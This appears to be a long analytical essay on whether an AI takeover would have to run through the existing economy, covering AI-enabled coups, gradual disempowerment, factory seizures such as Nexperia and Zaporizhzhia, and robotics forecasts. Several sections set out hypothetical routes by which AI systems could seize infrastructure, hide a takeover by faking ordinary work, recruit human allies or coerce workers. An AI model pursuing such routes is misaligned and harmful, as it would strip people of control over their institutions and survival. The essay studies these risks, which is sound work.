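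METR, an outside organization, checked part of this by examining Anthropic's internal data over about eleven weeks and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help explained much of the speedup (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). But much of the evidence could support more than one interpretation, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

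Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's account of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the model's unusually good results to more computing power and investment. Weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). He also stressed that people would keep overseeing the process.

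Anthropic's 26% is a share of research, so it can't be compared with the 12% of Google's code changes that needed no human help. Neither company has published a figure for how often AI decides what the company should work on, and an AI system can do most of an organisation's work while directing very little of it.

Delegation is spreading outside the laboratories too. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people handing over tasks with real consequences. Claude users are not typical of managers, and a task that is consequential for one person may be trivial for a chipmaker.

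Companies can take back the jobs they give to AI systems. Company law also generally holds human directors responsible for large decisions, so an AI system that recommends a $25 billion fab still needs a board to approve the spending. The board can refuse, though its approval is a weaker check if the AI system is its only source of advice.

### Governments

Whoever controls a government can also direct companies that the government doesn't own. The American federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than the highest cost estimate for the minimum base. It can also give orders to private factories, as it did in 1942, or become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took nearly 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that it had already promised the company. The deal gave the government no board seat, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters,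 but it can still influence chipmakers through tariffs, subsidies and export licences. It can also expropriate a factory, but the factory might not keep working.

Getting control of a government is the hard part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might do it with AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders, officials to carry out their policies, and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler falls.

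AI that could replace all of them would remove that check. In one of the paper's scenarios, military rivalry leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry, and the manufacturer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. In another, a popular president fills the civil service with AI systems that put presidential instructions first, and the courts allow it. Replacing manual workers as well would require cheap robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

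Humans stage these coups, so the coups don't by themselves give AI systems control. But Forethought thinks a leader might use AI systems with hidden goals, and that such a coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves. According to a comment on the forum post *AI-enabled coups*, a leader who has replaced people with AI systems has to trust those systems and can't easily use people to control them.

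Most of Forethought's proposed defences are meant to keep power spread out. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person would direct enough of it to stage a coup. AI developers would share their most capable systems with several independent groups. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, so it wants them in place before anyone has a clear opportunity to seize power.

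### Could AI get control without anyone seizing it?

*Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that institutions serve people partly because of formal controls, such as votes, laws and property rights, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to treat people tolerably well. AI weakens that need each time it replaces somebody. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, loses much of its reason to keep voters content and can more easily ignore the formal controls.

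When people lose control in one area, they lose it in others too. Companies run by AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch could make handing over more decisions seem normal. The loss of control would be global and probably permanent. It might end in human extinction, because people need land, food and energy that AI systems could put to other uses.

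David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, compares people's position to that of past elites. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power and later became figureheads. The British tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it.

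The comparison with kings also counts against the argument, because Parliament gained its power partly by force. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and another revolt removed James II from the throne. Later kings gave up their powers more peacefully, partly because they knew what had happened to those two. If AI followed the same pattern, there would be an open struggle in at least some countries.

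Tom Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's industrial estimates, wrote the most detailed reply. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), he accepts that human wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because AI workers are easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever was left. People could use AI systems to invest their money as skilfully as anyone else.

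This would leave a few people very rich and most with little influence. Davidson thinks that is a serious risk, but a different one from all humans losing control. He asks why the presidents and company heads at the top would let themselves lose control, since there would be only a few dozen of them, with AI advisers to warn them and every reason to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing control even though AI systems did what people wanted is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

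Davidson's argument about ownership works only while the state protects property. People who lose their savings today can usually still earn a living, but if nobody could earn wages, owners who lost their property would have no income and little to bargain with. Shares would have value only if courts and police, which might themselves be largely automated, were willing to enforce ownership. The leaders' interests are also less clear than he suggests. Some might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI systems take over afterwards, and rivals who refused such bargains might fall behind.

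Davidson himself describes a version he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and their systems don't seek power but waste some resources on worthless aims. Firms that accept this waste grow faster than those that don't. People who profit from the arrangement come to believe it is harmless, and prefer AI systems that agree with them. People who object keep their investments but own a smaller share of the economy every year. This scenario requires the AI systems' goals to be slightly wrong and stay wrong for years. Davidson doubts that would happen, because people would have millions of very capable AI systems working on the problem.

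The two sides disagree less about economics than about what "aligned" AI would be aligned to. Davidson imagines systems that faithfully serve particular people, who would therefore keep control. If the systems instead faithfully served an institution, such as a ministry or a company, the people in charge of it could be left with little to do except formally approve decisions.

### When influence becomes hard to withdraw

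People can take back every kind of influence described here, but not equally fast.

| How the AI system gets influence | Who can end it | How soon | What would slow them down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | the cloud company | from immediately to the end of the contract | the tenant provides most of its income |
| Ordering chips | the supplier or a government | months, as with Huawei | the supplier has built plant that only this customer wants |
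| Shareholders' votes | other shareholders | the next meeting | founders' extra votes |
| Managing or working | the employer | a day on paper, years if the human staff have left | rivals that keep using AI |
| Influence over a government | voters, courts, legislators, officials | from days to years | AI systems have replaced the officials and soldiers |

A simple comparison shows why delay matters. Ignoring interest, an employer gains by withdrawing an AI system if

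p × H > S + B

where p is the chance that the system will do serious harm, H is what that harm would cost the employer, S is the cost of switching back to people, and B is the savings the employer would give up. Suppose the system saves $1 billion a year for ten years, so B is $10 billion. If the old staff are still around, S might be $2 billion. With H at $100 billion, the employer should withdraw the system if p is above 12%. Once the staff have retired and nobody has trained replacements, S might be $15 billion, and the threshold rises to 25%.

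These numbers are invented, but the formula also shows why employers might wait too long even early on. If the harm would cost everyone else another $10 trillion, a government that counted all the losses would want to withdraw the system at a p of about 0.12%, a hundredth of the employer's threshold. A company that withdraws alone also loses business to the others, which raises its B. A rule covering every company would remove that problem within a country, but not between countries.

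Davidson argues that people could deal with these problems as they appear, because gradual change gives more warning than a sudden attack. That is true, but switching back may become more expensive during the same years. The outcome depends on whether people notice clear harm while they still have the staff, skills and spare suppliers to do without the system.

People might act before there is clear harm. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing many processes that speed up the loss of control and none that slow it down. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI because of what they think is coming, much as customers can ruin a healthy bank by believing it will fail. The paper's historical evidence is about earlier technologies, so it can't show that resistance to AI would succeed or be well aimed, but it does make a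 long decline with no opposition look unlikely.

An AI system's influence would be harder to withdraw if it came through several channels at once. A system that ran a large company's purchasing could become the most important customer of the company's suppliers. If the company then removed the system, the suppliers would lose money, and so would towns that relied on their taxes, which would give politicians a reason to object. All of these people could oppose the removal simply because they expected to be worse off without the system, even if they disliked it or didn't know what it wanted.

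Even then, an AI system would depend on human labour until it passed Cotra's self-sufficiency test. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of about 62% over six years. The people who repair power lines and chip-making machines could do far more damage to an AI system they had turned against. But they would have to agree that the system was dangerous and stop work together, when many of their neighbours' jobs and pensions might depend on it.

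## Would seized factories keep running, and who would run them?

Seized factories have usually kept producing as long as most of their workers stayed and supplies kept coming. Conquerors have made a lot of money this way, even from advanced industrial countries. Chip plants would be harder to exploit, because each one relies on companies in several other countries that could stop helping. An AI system might also know exactly how to run one but, unlike human conquerors, be unable to do the physical work itself.

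### What a plant needs besides its machines

In February 2021, a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's chip plant in Austin, Texas. The plant took about six weeks to return to normal output, even though Samsung had its own engineers on site and suppliers who wanted to help. Someone who had just taken the plant by force could not count on the engineers or the suppliers.

Staff matter so much because chipmaking leaves little room for error. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips work. At 99.9% per step, the share falls to 37%, and at 99.5%, to below 1%. So a new crew could do every step almost as well as the old one and still produce almost no working chips. Real fabs are more forgiving, since engineers catch some faults and repeat the step, but they still depend heavily on tacit knowledge,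 which is know-how that nobody has written down. For example, an engineer may know that one machine needs a slightly different setting after cleaning.

Some of the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing chips keep for only a few months, even in cold storage, so a captor couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. Spare parts would last until a machine needed one that wasn't in stock. Toolmakers' engineers also help to diagnose faults, often remotely, and without them finding a fault might take weeks instead of hours. TSMC would also have nothing to make without its customers' designs, but that problem is the easiest for an AI system to solve, because it could design chips for its own use.

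Power stations are less delicate, but a gas plant stops soon after its fuel supply does, and any station needs a working grid to carry its electricity. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, but it needs electricity for cooling even after it has shut down.

### What earlier conquerors got out of factories

*Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), by the political scientist Peter Liberman, concludes that a ruthless conqueror could profit greatly from seizing an industrial country. Liberman's cases included Germany's occupations in both world wars, Japan's empire and the Soviet bloc. He was testing an argument, made since before the First World War, that such conquests can't pay because an industrial country's wealth depends on trade and willing workers.

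In the worst years of the Second World War, French payments to Germany exceeded a third of France's national income. By then, French industrial output had fallen well over a third below its pre-war level, partly because coal and raw materials were scarce. Germany still gained far more than it spent, because it paid so little for the remaining output.

Liberman thinks modern societies are easy to exploit because they are rich and easy to control. People who buy their food with wages can't go without an employer for long, and railways, telephones and records let a few officials supervise millions of people. Managers often cooperate to keep their firms alive. Anyone who thinks of resisting also has to worry about being the only one to do it.

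Resistance did work for a while in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region. French and Belgian troops occupied it in January 1923 to collect overdue reparations. The German government told miners, officials and railway workers not to cooperate, and paid them while they stayed away from work. Coal deliveries collapsed, and the occupiers had to bring in thousands of their own railwaymen. But paying for the campaign helped destroy the German currency, and the government ended it in September. Although the occupiers had held the region all year, they got little out of it until the mine owners agreed, within about two months of the campaign's end, to deliver coal again.

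After 1945, the Soviet Union dismantled thousands of plants in its zone of Germany to take their machines home. By the usual estimates, these plants had held around a third of the zone's industrial capacity. In *The Russians in Germany* (1995), the historian Norman Naimark describes rival Soviet agencies stripping factories in a hurry, and machines rusting beside railway lines. In 1946 Soviet officials largely changed course. They turned about 200 of the most important remaining plants into Soviet-owned companies, left them in Germany with their German workers, and took much of the output. These plants made roughly a fifth to a third of the zone's industrial goods.

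In 1945, before handing the city of Jena to Soviet troops, the American army took away about 80 managers and scientists from the optics company Carl Zeiss, who started a new Zeiss company in West Germany. The Soviet Union then removed most of the machines from Jena, along with a few hundred more specialists. A factory in Kyiv used German tools, and at first German technicians, to make copies of a Zeiss camera for decades. The staff who remained in Jena rebuilt their factory and were soon making optical instruments again.

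Skilled people recovered with few machines, and machines were useful when skilled people came with them, which is good evidence for the value of know-how. But optical workers in 1946 could make or find much of the equipment they needed, and nobody could do that with an extreme-ultraviolet machine.

### Why chip plants might yield less

Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, doubts that Liberman's conclusion still holds for the most advanced economies. In *Producing Security* (2005), he argues that a conqueror can't easily force people to innovate. A guard can measure how much coal a miner digs but can't tell whether an engineer is keeping a good idea quiet. The tight control that makes a population easy to exploit also makes new ideas less likely. Brooks adds that companies now spread production over many countries, so conquering one country may yield only part of a supply chain, and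 foreign investors would probably stay away afterwards.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a similar point about his own company in a 2022 CNN interview. He said nobody could control TSMC by force, because an invasion would leave its fabs unable to operate. They need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis. Liu had an obvious reason to discourage an invasion, but his account fits what chipmakers buy and from whom.

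Suppliers may be able to shut down machines remotely as well as withhold parts. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable ASML's most advanced machines this way if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reportedly told Dutch officials about this ability. The companies declined to comment, and nobody has had to disable a fab this way.

Seized machinery can sometimes be disabled remotely. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of John Deere equipment from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the new owners found that somebody had locked it remotely. They could still have sold it for parts. A remote lock helps whoever controls it, so it would be useful against an AI system only if people kept control of the lock.

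### Nexperia

The chip industry has since had a real dispute of this kind, though without military force. Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips. Some cars contain hundreds of them.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a law that nobody had invoked since 1952 to stop the chipmaker Nexperia from moving its technology and production out of Europe, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025). In a separate case started by some of Nexperia's board members, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and gave a trustee control of all but one of the company's shares. The ministry told the BBC that its order was not a takeover (*Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*), but together the minister and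 the court had taken control of the company away from its owner.

They could not control what happened in China. Nexperia makes its wafers in Germany and Britain, and about 70% of the chips then went to China for packaging. On 4 October China's commerce ministry blocked Nexperia from exporting chips. On 26 October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the main Chinese plant, in Dongguan, saying that local managers had broken the payment terms. By the end of the month some chips cost more than ten times as much as before (Reuters, *Auto Chip Squeeze Worsens As Nexperia Cuts Wafers to China*, 2025). Honda stopped making cars in Mexico because it couldn't get enough chips (Saha, *Honda halts Mexico car production amid chip supply disputes*, 2025).

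The Dutch government suspended its order in November, and deliveries had partly resumed by December, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. But the company stayed split. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the Dutch side lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, resulting in losses of $1.18 billion, more than half of a year's revenue. Revenue for 2025 fell by only about 1%, to $2.04 billion, but this understates the damage because the split happened after three quarters of the year had passed.

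Each half of the company then began replacing what the other had supplied. The Dutch side invested in its own plants and hired outside manufacturers. The Chinese side looked for local wafers, and the head of Nexperia China told Yicai that trial production with them began in July and August 2026. He expected the three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. He had an incentive to sound confident to customers, and the same article suggests that competitors had meanwhile taken some of Nexperia China's market share.

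In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered further measures against Wingtech, which replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). So more than a year after the earlier order, each side controls roughly the factories on its own territory.

This case supports Brooks's point about scattered production, but it also shows that a company can repair the damage. Each half of Nexperia needed roughly a year to begin working without the other, and could do so because many companies make simple chips. Someone who seized the fabs that make AI processors would have far fewer replacement suppliers and would probably need much longer.

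### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

In March 2022, Russian forces seized Europe's largest nuclear power plant, Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine, which has six reactors and a capacity of 5.7 gigawatts. Building a copy would cost about $90 billion at the price per gigawatt of the new Vogtle reactors in Georgia.

For the first six months, the Zaporizhzhia plant continued to supply electricity, mostly to Ukraine, because Ukrainian staff kept running it under Russian guard. It has supplied none since its last reactor stopped feeding the grid in September 2022. All six reactors are in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

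The plant now consumes electricity instead, to keep its fuel cool. On 25 November 2026 it lost its only remaining outside power line, which left it without outside power for the 28th time since the invasion. Diesel generators took over, and staff turned off the heating to save diesel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, then arranged its ninth local ceasefire for repairs, which began on 5 December. Days earlier the plant had received what was reportedly its first diesel delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026).

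The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has lost most of its licensed reactor operators. It had 159 before the invasion, and Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that used to run the plant, says 22 are left. Training each one takes about ten years. Rosatom, the Russian state company now in charge, pressed the staff to sign new contracts, and 2,500 refused, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators*. Energoatom says Russia detained and tortured people who refused.

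Energoatom is a party to the dispute, but the IAEA also reported a steep fall in staff. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in January 2023 that the number of employees had dropped from around 10,000 to 3,000 or less, which he thought enough for a plant that was barely operating, the Kyiv Independent reported. By 2024 Rosatom employed 4,500 people there, according to the Stimson Center's *The Enduring Risk of Human Error at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. So even Russia, with its large nuclear industry, had not fully replaced the people who left.

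Staffing was only one cause of the shutdown. The plant stands on the front line, and the reservoir that supplied its cooling water drained after the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in 2023, so it couldn't have run normally even with its full staff. Russia did gain the power to deny Ukraine a plant that used to make about a fifth of the country's electricity. An AI system that wanted to weaken its opponents might settle for that, but the idle plant wouldn't supply electricity for its chips.

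### A conqueror with knowledge but no hands

Germany had millions of workers and soldiers but needed French managers to run French factories. An AI system could have the expertise but lack the workers and soldiers. If it had learned how to run a fab, it could put a copy of its best engineer in every control room on every shift, and none of the copies would flee or secretly work slowly. Brooks's argument that nobody can force engineers to innovate would then be much weaker, because the AI system could do the innovating.

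His argument about scattered production would still hold almost entirely. An AI system that held TSMC's fabs and knew everything its engineers know would still need ASML's parts and Japanese chemicals. At Zaporizhzhia, a perfect reactor operator would still have had no reservoir and would have depended on one unreliable power line.

Liberman's argument would apply in part. An AI system that controlled wages or food supplies could put the same pressure on workers as an occupying army, and would be better at watching them. But Germany could also send troops when threats failed. Without robots, the AI system would need people to enforce its threats, which would be easier if it already had influence over a government.

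The takeovers in these cases were also open, whereas an AI system might hide its own. Ukraine knew who had taken its power station, and China knew what the Dutch minister had done. A supplier can only cut off a captor it knows about, so a system that took control secretly might keep receiving every delivery. But it would have to keep looking like an ordinary manager or customer, which would limit what it could make.

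Once people found out, the captor would have to defend what it held. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, and that data centres are among the exposed parts. They are writing about governments deterring each other, but a data centre would be no less exposed if an AI system held it. It is too big to hide, as Epoch AI's satellite counts show, and it can't be moved quickly. People might hesitate to damage facilities they hoped to get back, especially if hospitals and banks used the same servers. Their hesitation would protect the AI system only while they thought recovery was possible.

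### How much could machines do alone?

How many people a captor needs depends on how much machines can do without them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three levels of machine capability by asking what would happen to a sector's output if either the people or the AI systems disappeared.

A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce anything without people, however badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a strong chess program down.

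These invented numbers show how the levels might look in a fab that makes 100 wafers a day with people and AI systems working together:

| | Wafers a day without people | Wafers a day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 60 |
| Parity | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 20 |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. A farm would lose most of its harvest without its tractors and all of it without the farmer.

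An AI system would not need to run captured fabs as well as humans do in order to survive. Renewing today's AI computing capacity would take only about 6% of TSMC's output, so adequate performance might be nearly enough if it extended to the whole supply chain. If machines could run a fab alone at 45% of normal output but couldn't make one essential chemical, production would stop when the stock ran out.

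Cotra applies the levels separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from fabs to power plants. She thinks research is very close to adequacy and might reach parity a couple of years later, then supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including mining and making chips. She thinks production would then depend mainly on building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

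A research laboratory can start using a better AI system the day it is ready, but somebody has to build, deliver and repair each robot.

### Cotra and Lee on the missing workers

Cotra and Lee disagree most about this physical work. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and possibly within five. Lee thinks the chance of this within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

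Lee's main reason is that robots have repeatedly spread more slowly than their early success suggested. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunch. They worked well and he expected to see them everywhere soon, but most places still have none. Humanoid robots are a harder case because human hands are very sensitive and a human body can work for decades while repairing itself. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first good enough robot to the 100 million or more cheap, durable robots that could replace people.

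Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI would make existing designs much more useful. Factories already make thousands of humanoids a year. Lee agrees that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot, perhaps if the machines they operate had bigger knobs. Both say they would change their forecasts if robots improved much faster or slower than they expect.

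Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the fabs. This is because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop one particular machine from causing a fault.

Cotra suggests that AI systems might already know how to do fab workers' jobs, because chipmakers would profit from training them to do so. She also suggests that AI systems might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

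The first answer is convincing for jobs inside the fab, where automation is profitable, but less so for jobs at obscure suppliers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies have less reason to train AI for every small upstream job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps. If the first answer is right, an AI system that seized the fabs before it had learned the jobs would be in the position Lee describes, so it would do better to wait while chipmakers taught it.

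Under the second answer, progress would be limited by the three months a wafer takes to get through a fab. Ten full rounds of trial and error, one after another, would take two and a half years, however quickly the AI system analyzed the results. It could shorten this by testing many settings at once, checking wafers partway through and simulating some steps. Lee's "decades" seems too long for an AI system that learns much faster than people, but a few years without new chips is plausible. Most chips survive for six years or more, so the AI system could probably keep running through that gap if its power stayed on.

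### People as hands

An AI system that knew how to run factories but lacked the robots to do so could tell people what to do. Cotra asked Lee about a world in which millions of robots did most of the physical work and roughly a thousand unskilled people did the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI could direct them. Lee thinks such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, but with tens of millions of people rather than a thousand, because jobs such as mining and repairing cables are scattered all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

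Davidson and Hadshar expect very rapid industrial growth to begin with AI directing human workers, before robots take over the work. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would advise each of them moment by moment, improve whole factories, and coordinate large projects. Because this needs only better software, it could spread fairly quickly.

They guess that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

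- Workers would become about twice as productive, because AI would bring the average worker close to the best.
- Firms would become about three times as productive, because AI would run them as well as the best firms.
- There would be about twice as many manual workers, because people whose desk jobs had disappeared would join them.

Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10, but the total depends heavily on the inputs. The studies they cite give ranges of about 1.5 to 2 for the first factor and 1.7 to 3.7 for the second. With the low figures and no extra workers, the gain is only about 2.6 times, while the high figures and twice as many workers give nearly 15. Some of the gain may also be counted twice, because the best firms owe part of their performance to hiring good workers.

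In a captured factory the third factor wouldn't apply unless the AI system brought in new people, so the same guess gives a sixfold gain, or threefold if frightened or angry workers did half as much as willing ones. A threefold gain could still make up for losing two-thirds of the staff, provided instructions through an earpiece could replace the skills of those who left. The AI system could easily tell someone which bolt to turn, but it might not be able to talk an untrained person through a delicate repair.

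Lee hopes people would refuse to obey. Liberman's cases suggest that many would obey if their income depended on it and the orders seemed ordinary, and some of the staff at Zaporizhzhia did sign with Rosatom. But 2,500 of them refused under much worse pressure, and losing them mattered because it takes ten years to train an operator at the plant.

### Could a few robots start again?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI system might need far less than a working industrial base. In an online exchange, he imagined that everyone on Earth had died except for one AI system as clever as a brilliant scientist. It ran on a single chip and had a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. They could also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair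 each other.

Byrnes accepts that the copies would need a long time before they could make new chips, but he thinks they would have plenty of time. Solar panels last for about 30 years, and chips can last for decades if maintained. Failure records from the Titan supercomputer partly support the claim about chips. If chips kept failing at the rates recorded there, half would still work after about 8 years in the worst-cooled positions and about 40 years in the best-cooled.

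He also thinks a minimal chip industry could be much simpler than today's, which companies have designed to be cheap. Machines that draw patterns with a beam of electrons are far easier to build than ASML's, but so slow that nobody would use them for mass production. An AI system with no competitors could make up for this by building enormous numbers of them.

Another participant objected that without people the power grid would fail within days or weeks, and that robots would break down soon afterwards because their parts come from long supply chains. Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels so that his AI system wouldn't need the grid. The objector then conceded that such a system could rebuild, slowly and painfully, but still expected the first really dangerous AI systems to need much more computing power than Byrnes assumed.

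A 400-watt solar panel produces about 80 watts on average over day and night. A large AI chip such as the H100 uses 700 watts, so it would need about nine panels, plus batteries. If one copy of the AI needed a full rack of 72 newer chips, which uses about 120 kilowatts, two robots would have to collect, wire up and clean about 1,500 panels before the first copy could run. They might manage it if some other machine kept the original system running in the meantime.

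Byrnes chose a world without people to keep the argument simple, but this choice also removes most of the opposition. If people were still alive, they would own the chips and panels that the robots would collect, so the AI system would need to take this hardware by force, buy it, or persuade somebody to hand it over.

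## Does the cost gap mean that a takeover must use the existing economy?

The argument that a takeover has to run through the existing economy has four premises:

1. A takeover that lasts needs an industrial base that the AI system controls.
2. An independent base would cost trillions of dollars and take years to build.
3. No AI system could gather that much money and machinery without people noticing and stopping it.
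4. The AI system could get control of the existing base for much less.

The first three rule out building a separate base, and the fourth leaves capture possible. If the first three were true and the fourth false, AI systems could neither build a base nor capture the existing one, and no takeover could last.

The cost gap is a fairly convincing reason to think that a takeover would start with the existing economy. It is a weaker reason to think that an AI system would have to seize anything, because people are already paying for new industry and may put AI systems in charge of it.

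### Would an AI system need a base before it acted?

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes his team's study of the most extreme case, in which an AI system tries to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Making the planet too hot to live on would take a few hundred million tonnes of long-lasting greenhouse gases, so the AI system would need to control many chemical plants. Vermeer's team concluded that the system would also have to keep operating without human support, because it would need to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed.

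AI Impacts, a research group, agrees with Cotra that an AI system that killed everyone too early would probably destroy itself. The system might believe it could run the grid and make chips alone, but it could be confident only after trying. People might struggle to tell whether the system was lying about its goals, but they could spot it practising chipmaking much more easily.

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument ("TAI" is short for transformative AI). One reader replied that an AI system able to kill everyone at once would surely have foreseen the problem. Another expected the easiest path to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, perhaps for generations. A third worried about a weaker system that seized data centres and power, caused a catastrophe, and only later found that nobody was left to maintain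 it. An AI system's need for an industrial base can therefore protect people only if the system understands that need.

A competent system could also take control first and secure factories later. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes this point in reply to Vermeer, arguing that people would probably not regain control once they had lost it, so the AI system would not need to hurry. Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, says in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI system could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, and would need an independent robotic base only to rule without them.

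So a lasting takeover does need an industrial base, but the AI system needn't own one beforehand, and the base can have human workers.

### How small could it start?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI systems could defeat humanity even if each was only about as capable as a skilled person. His argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, rests on their numbers. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then provide

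10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year.

Existing chips would support fewer copies. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so on Karnofsky's assumptions it could run up to ten copies. The stock of AI chips in late 2025, equivalent to about 15 million H100s, could run up to 150 million. Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, suggests one H100 per AI worker as a possible assumption, which would reduce the number to 15 million.

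Karnofsky thinks a "relatively modest amount of property" safe from shutdown might be enough to begin with. Human allies could rent servers and buy land for a headquarters that they would officially own. Or the AI systems could stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work. From there they could earn money, recruit more people, develop weapons and break into other computers.

Rental prices suggest that "modest" is fair. Ten thousand H100s cost about $206 million a year at the March 2026 price, and could run between 10,000 and 100,000 copies of the AI. Many investment funds could afford that, but it would only pay for thinking. A headquarters would still need factories and suppliers to make anything.

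James Fodor, who wrote a critique of takeover scenarios including Karnofsky's, doubts that more thinking would achieve so much. He points out that the number of scientific papers published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious matching increase in the pace of progress. New weapons also need precise manufacturing, materials and repeated tests. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. An AI system that depended on money could have its accounts frozen, and one that openly held territory would face blockades and sanctions.

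The comparison with scientific papers is least persuasive for software, where an AI system can run its own experiments on a computer. Fodor's argument is stronger for hardware, but the AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario might not have to make much of it. He expects people to put AI in charge of many robots, vehicles and weapons because doing so is useful. The AI systems could then turn these against their owners, using the existing economy throughout.

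### Would people notice, and would they object?

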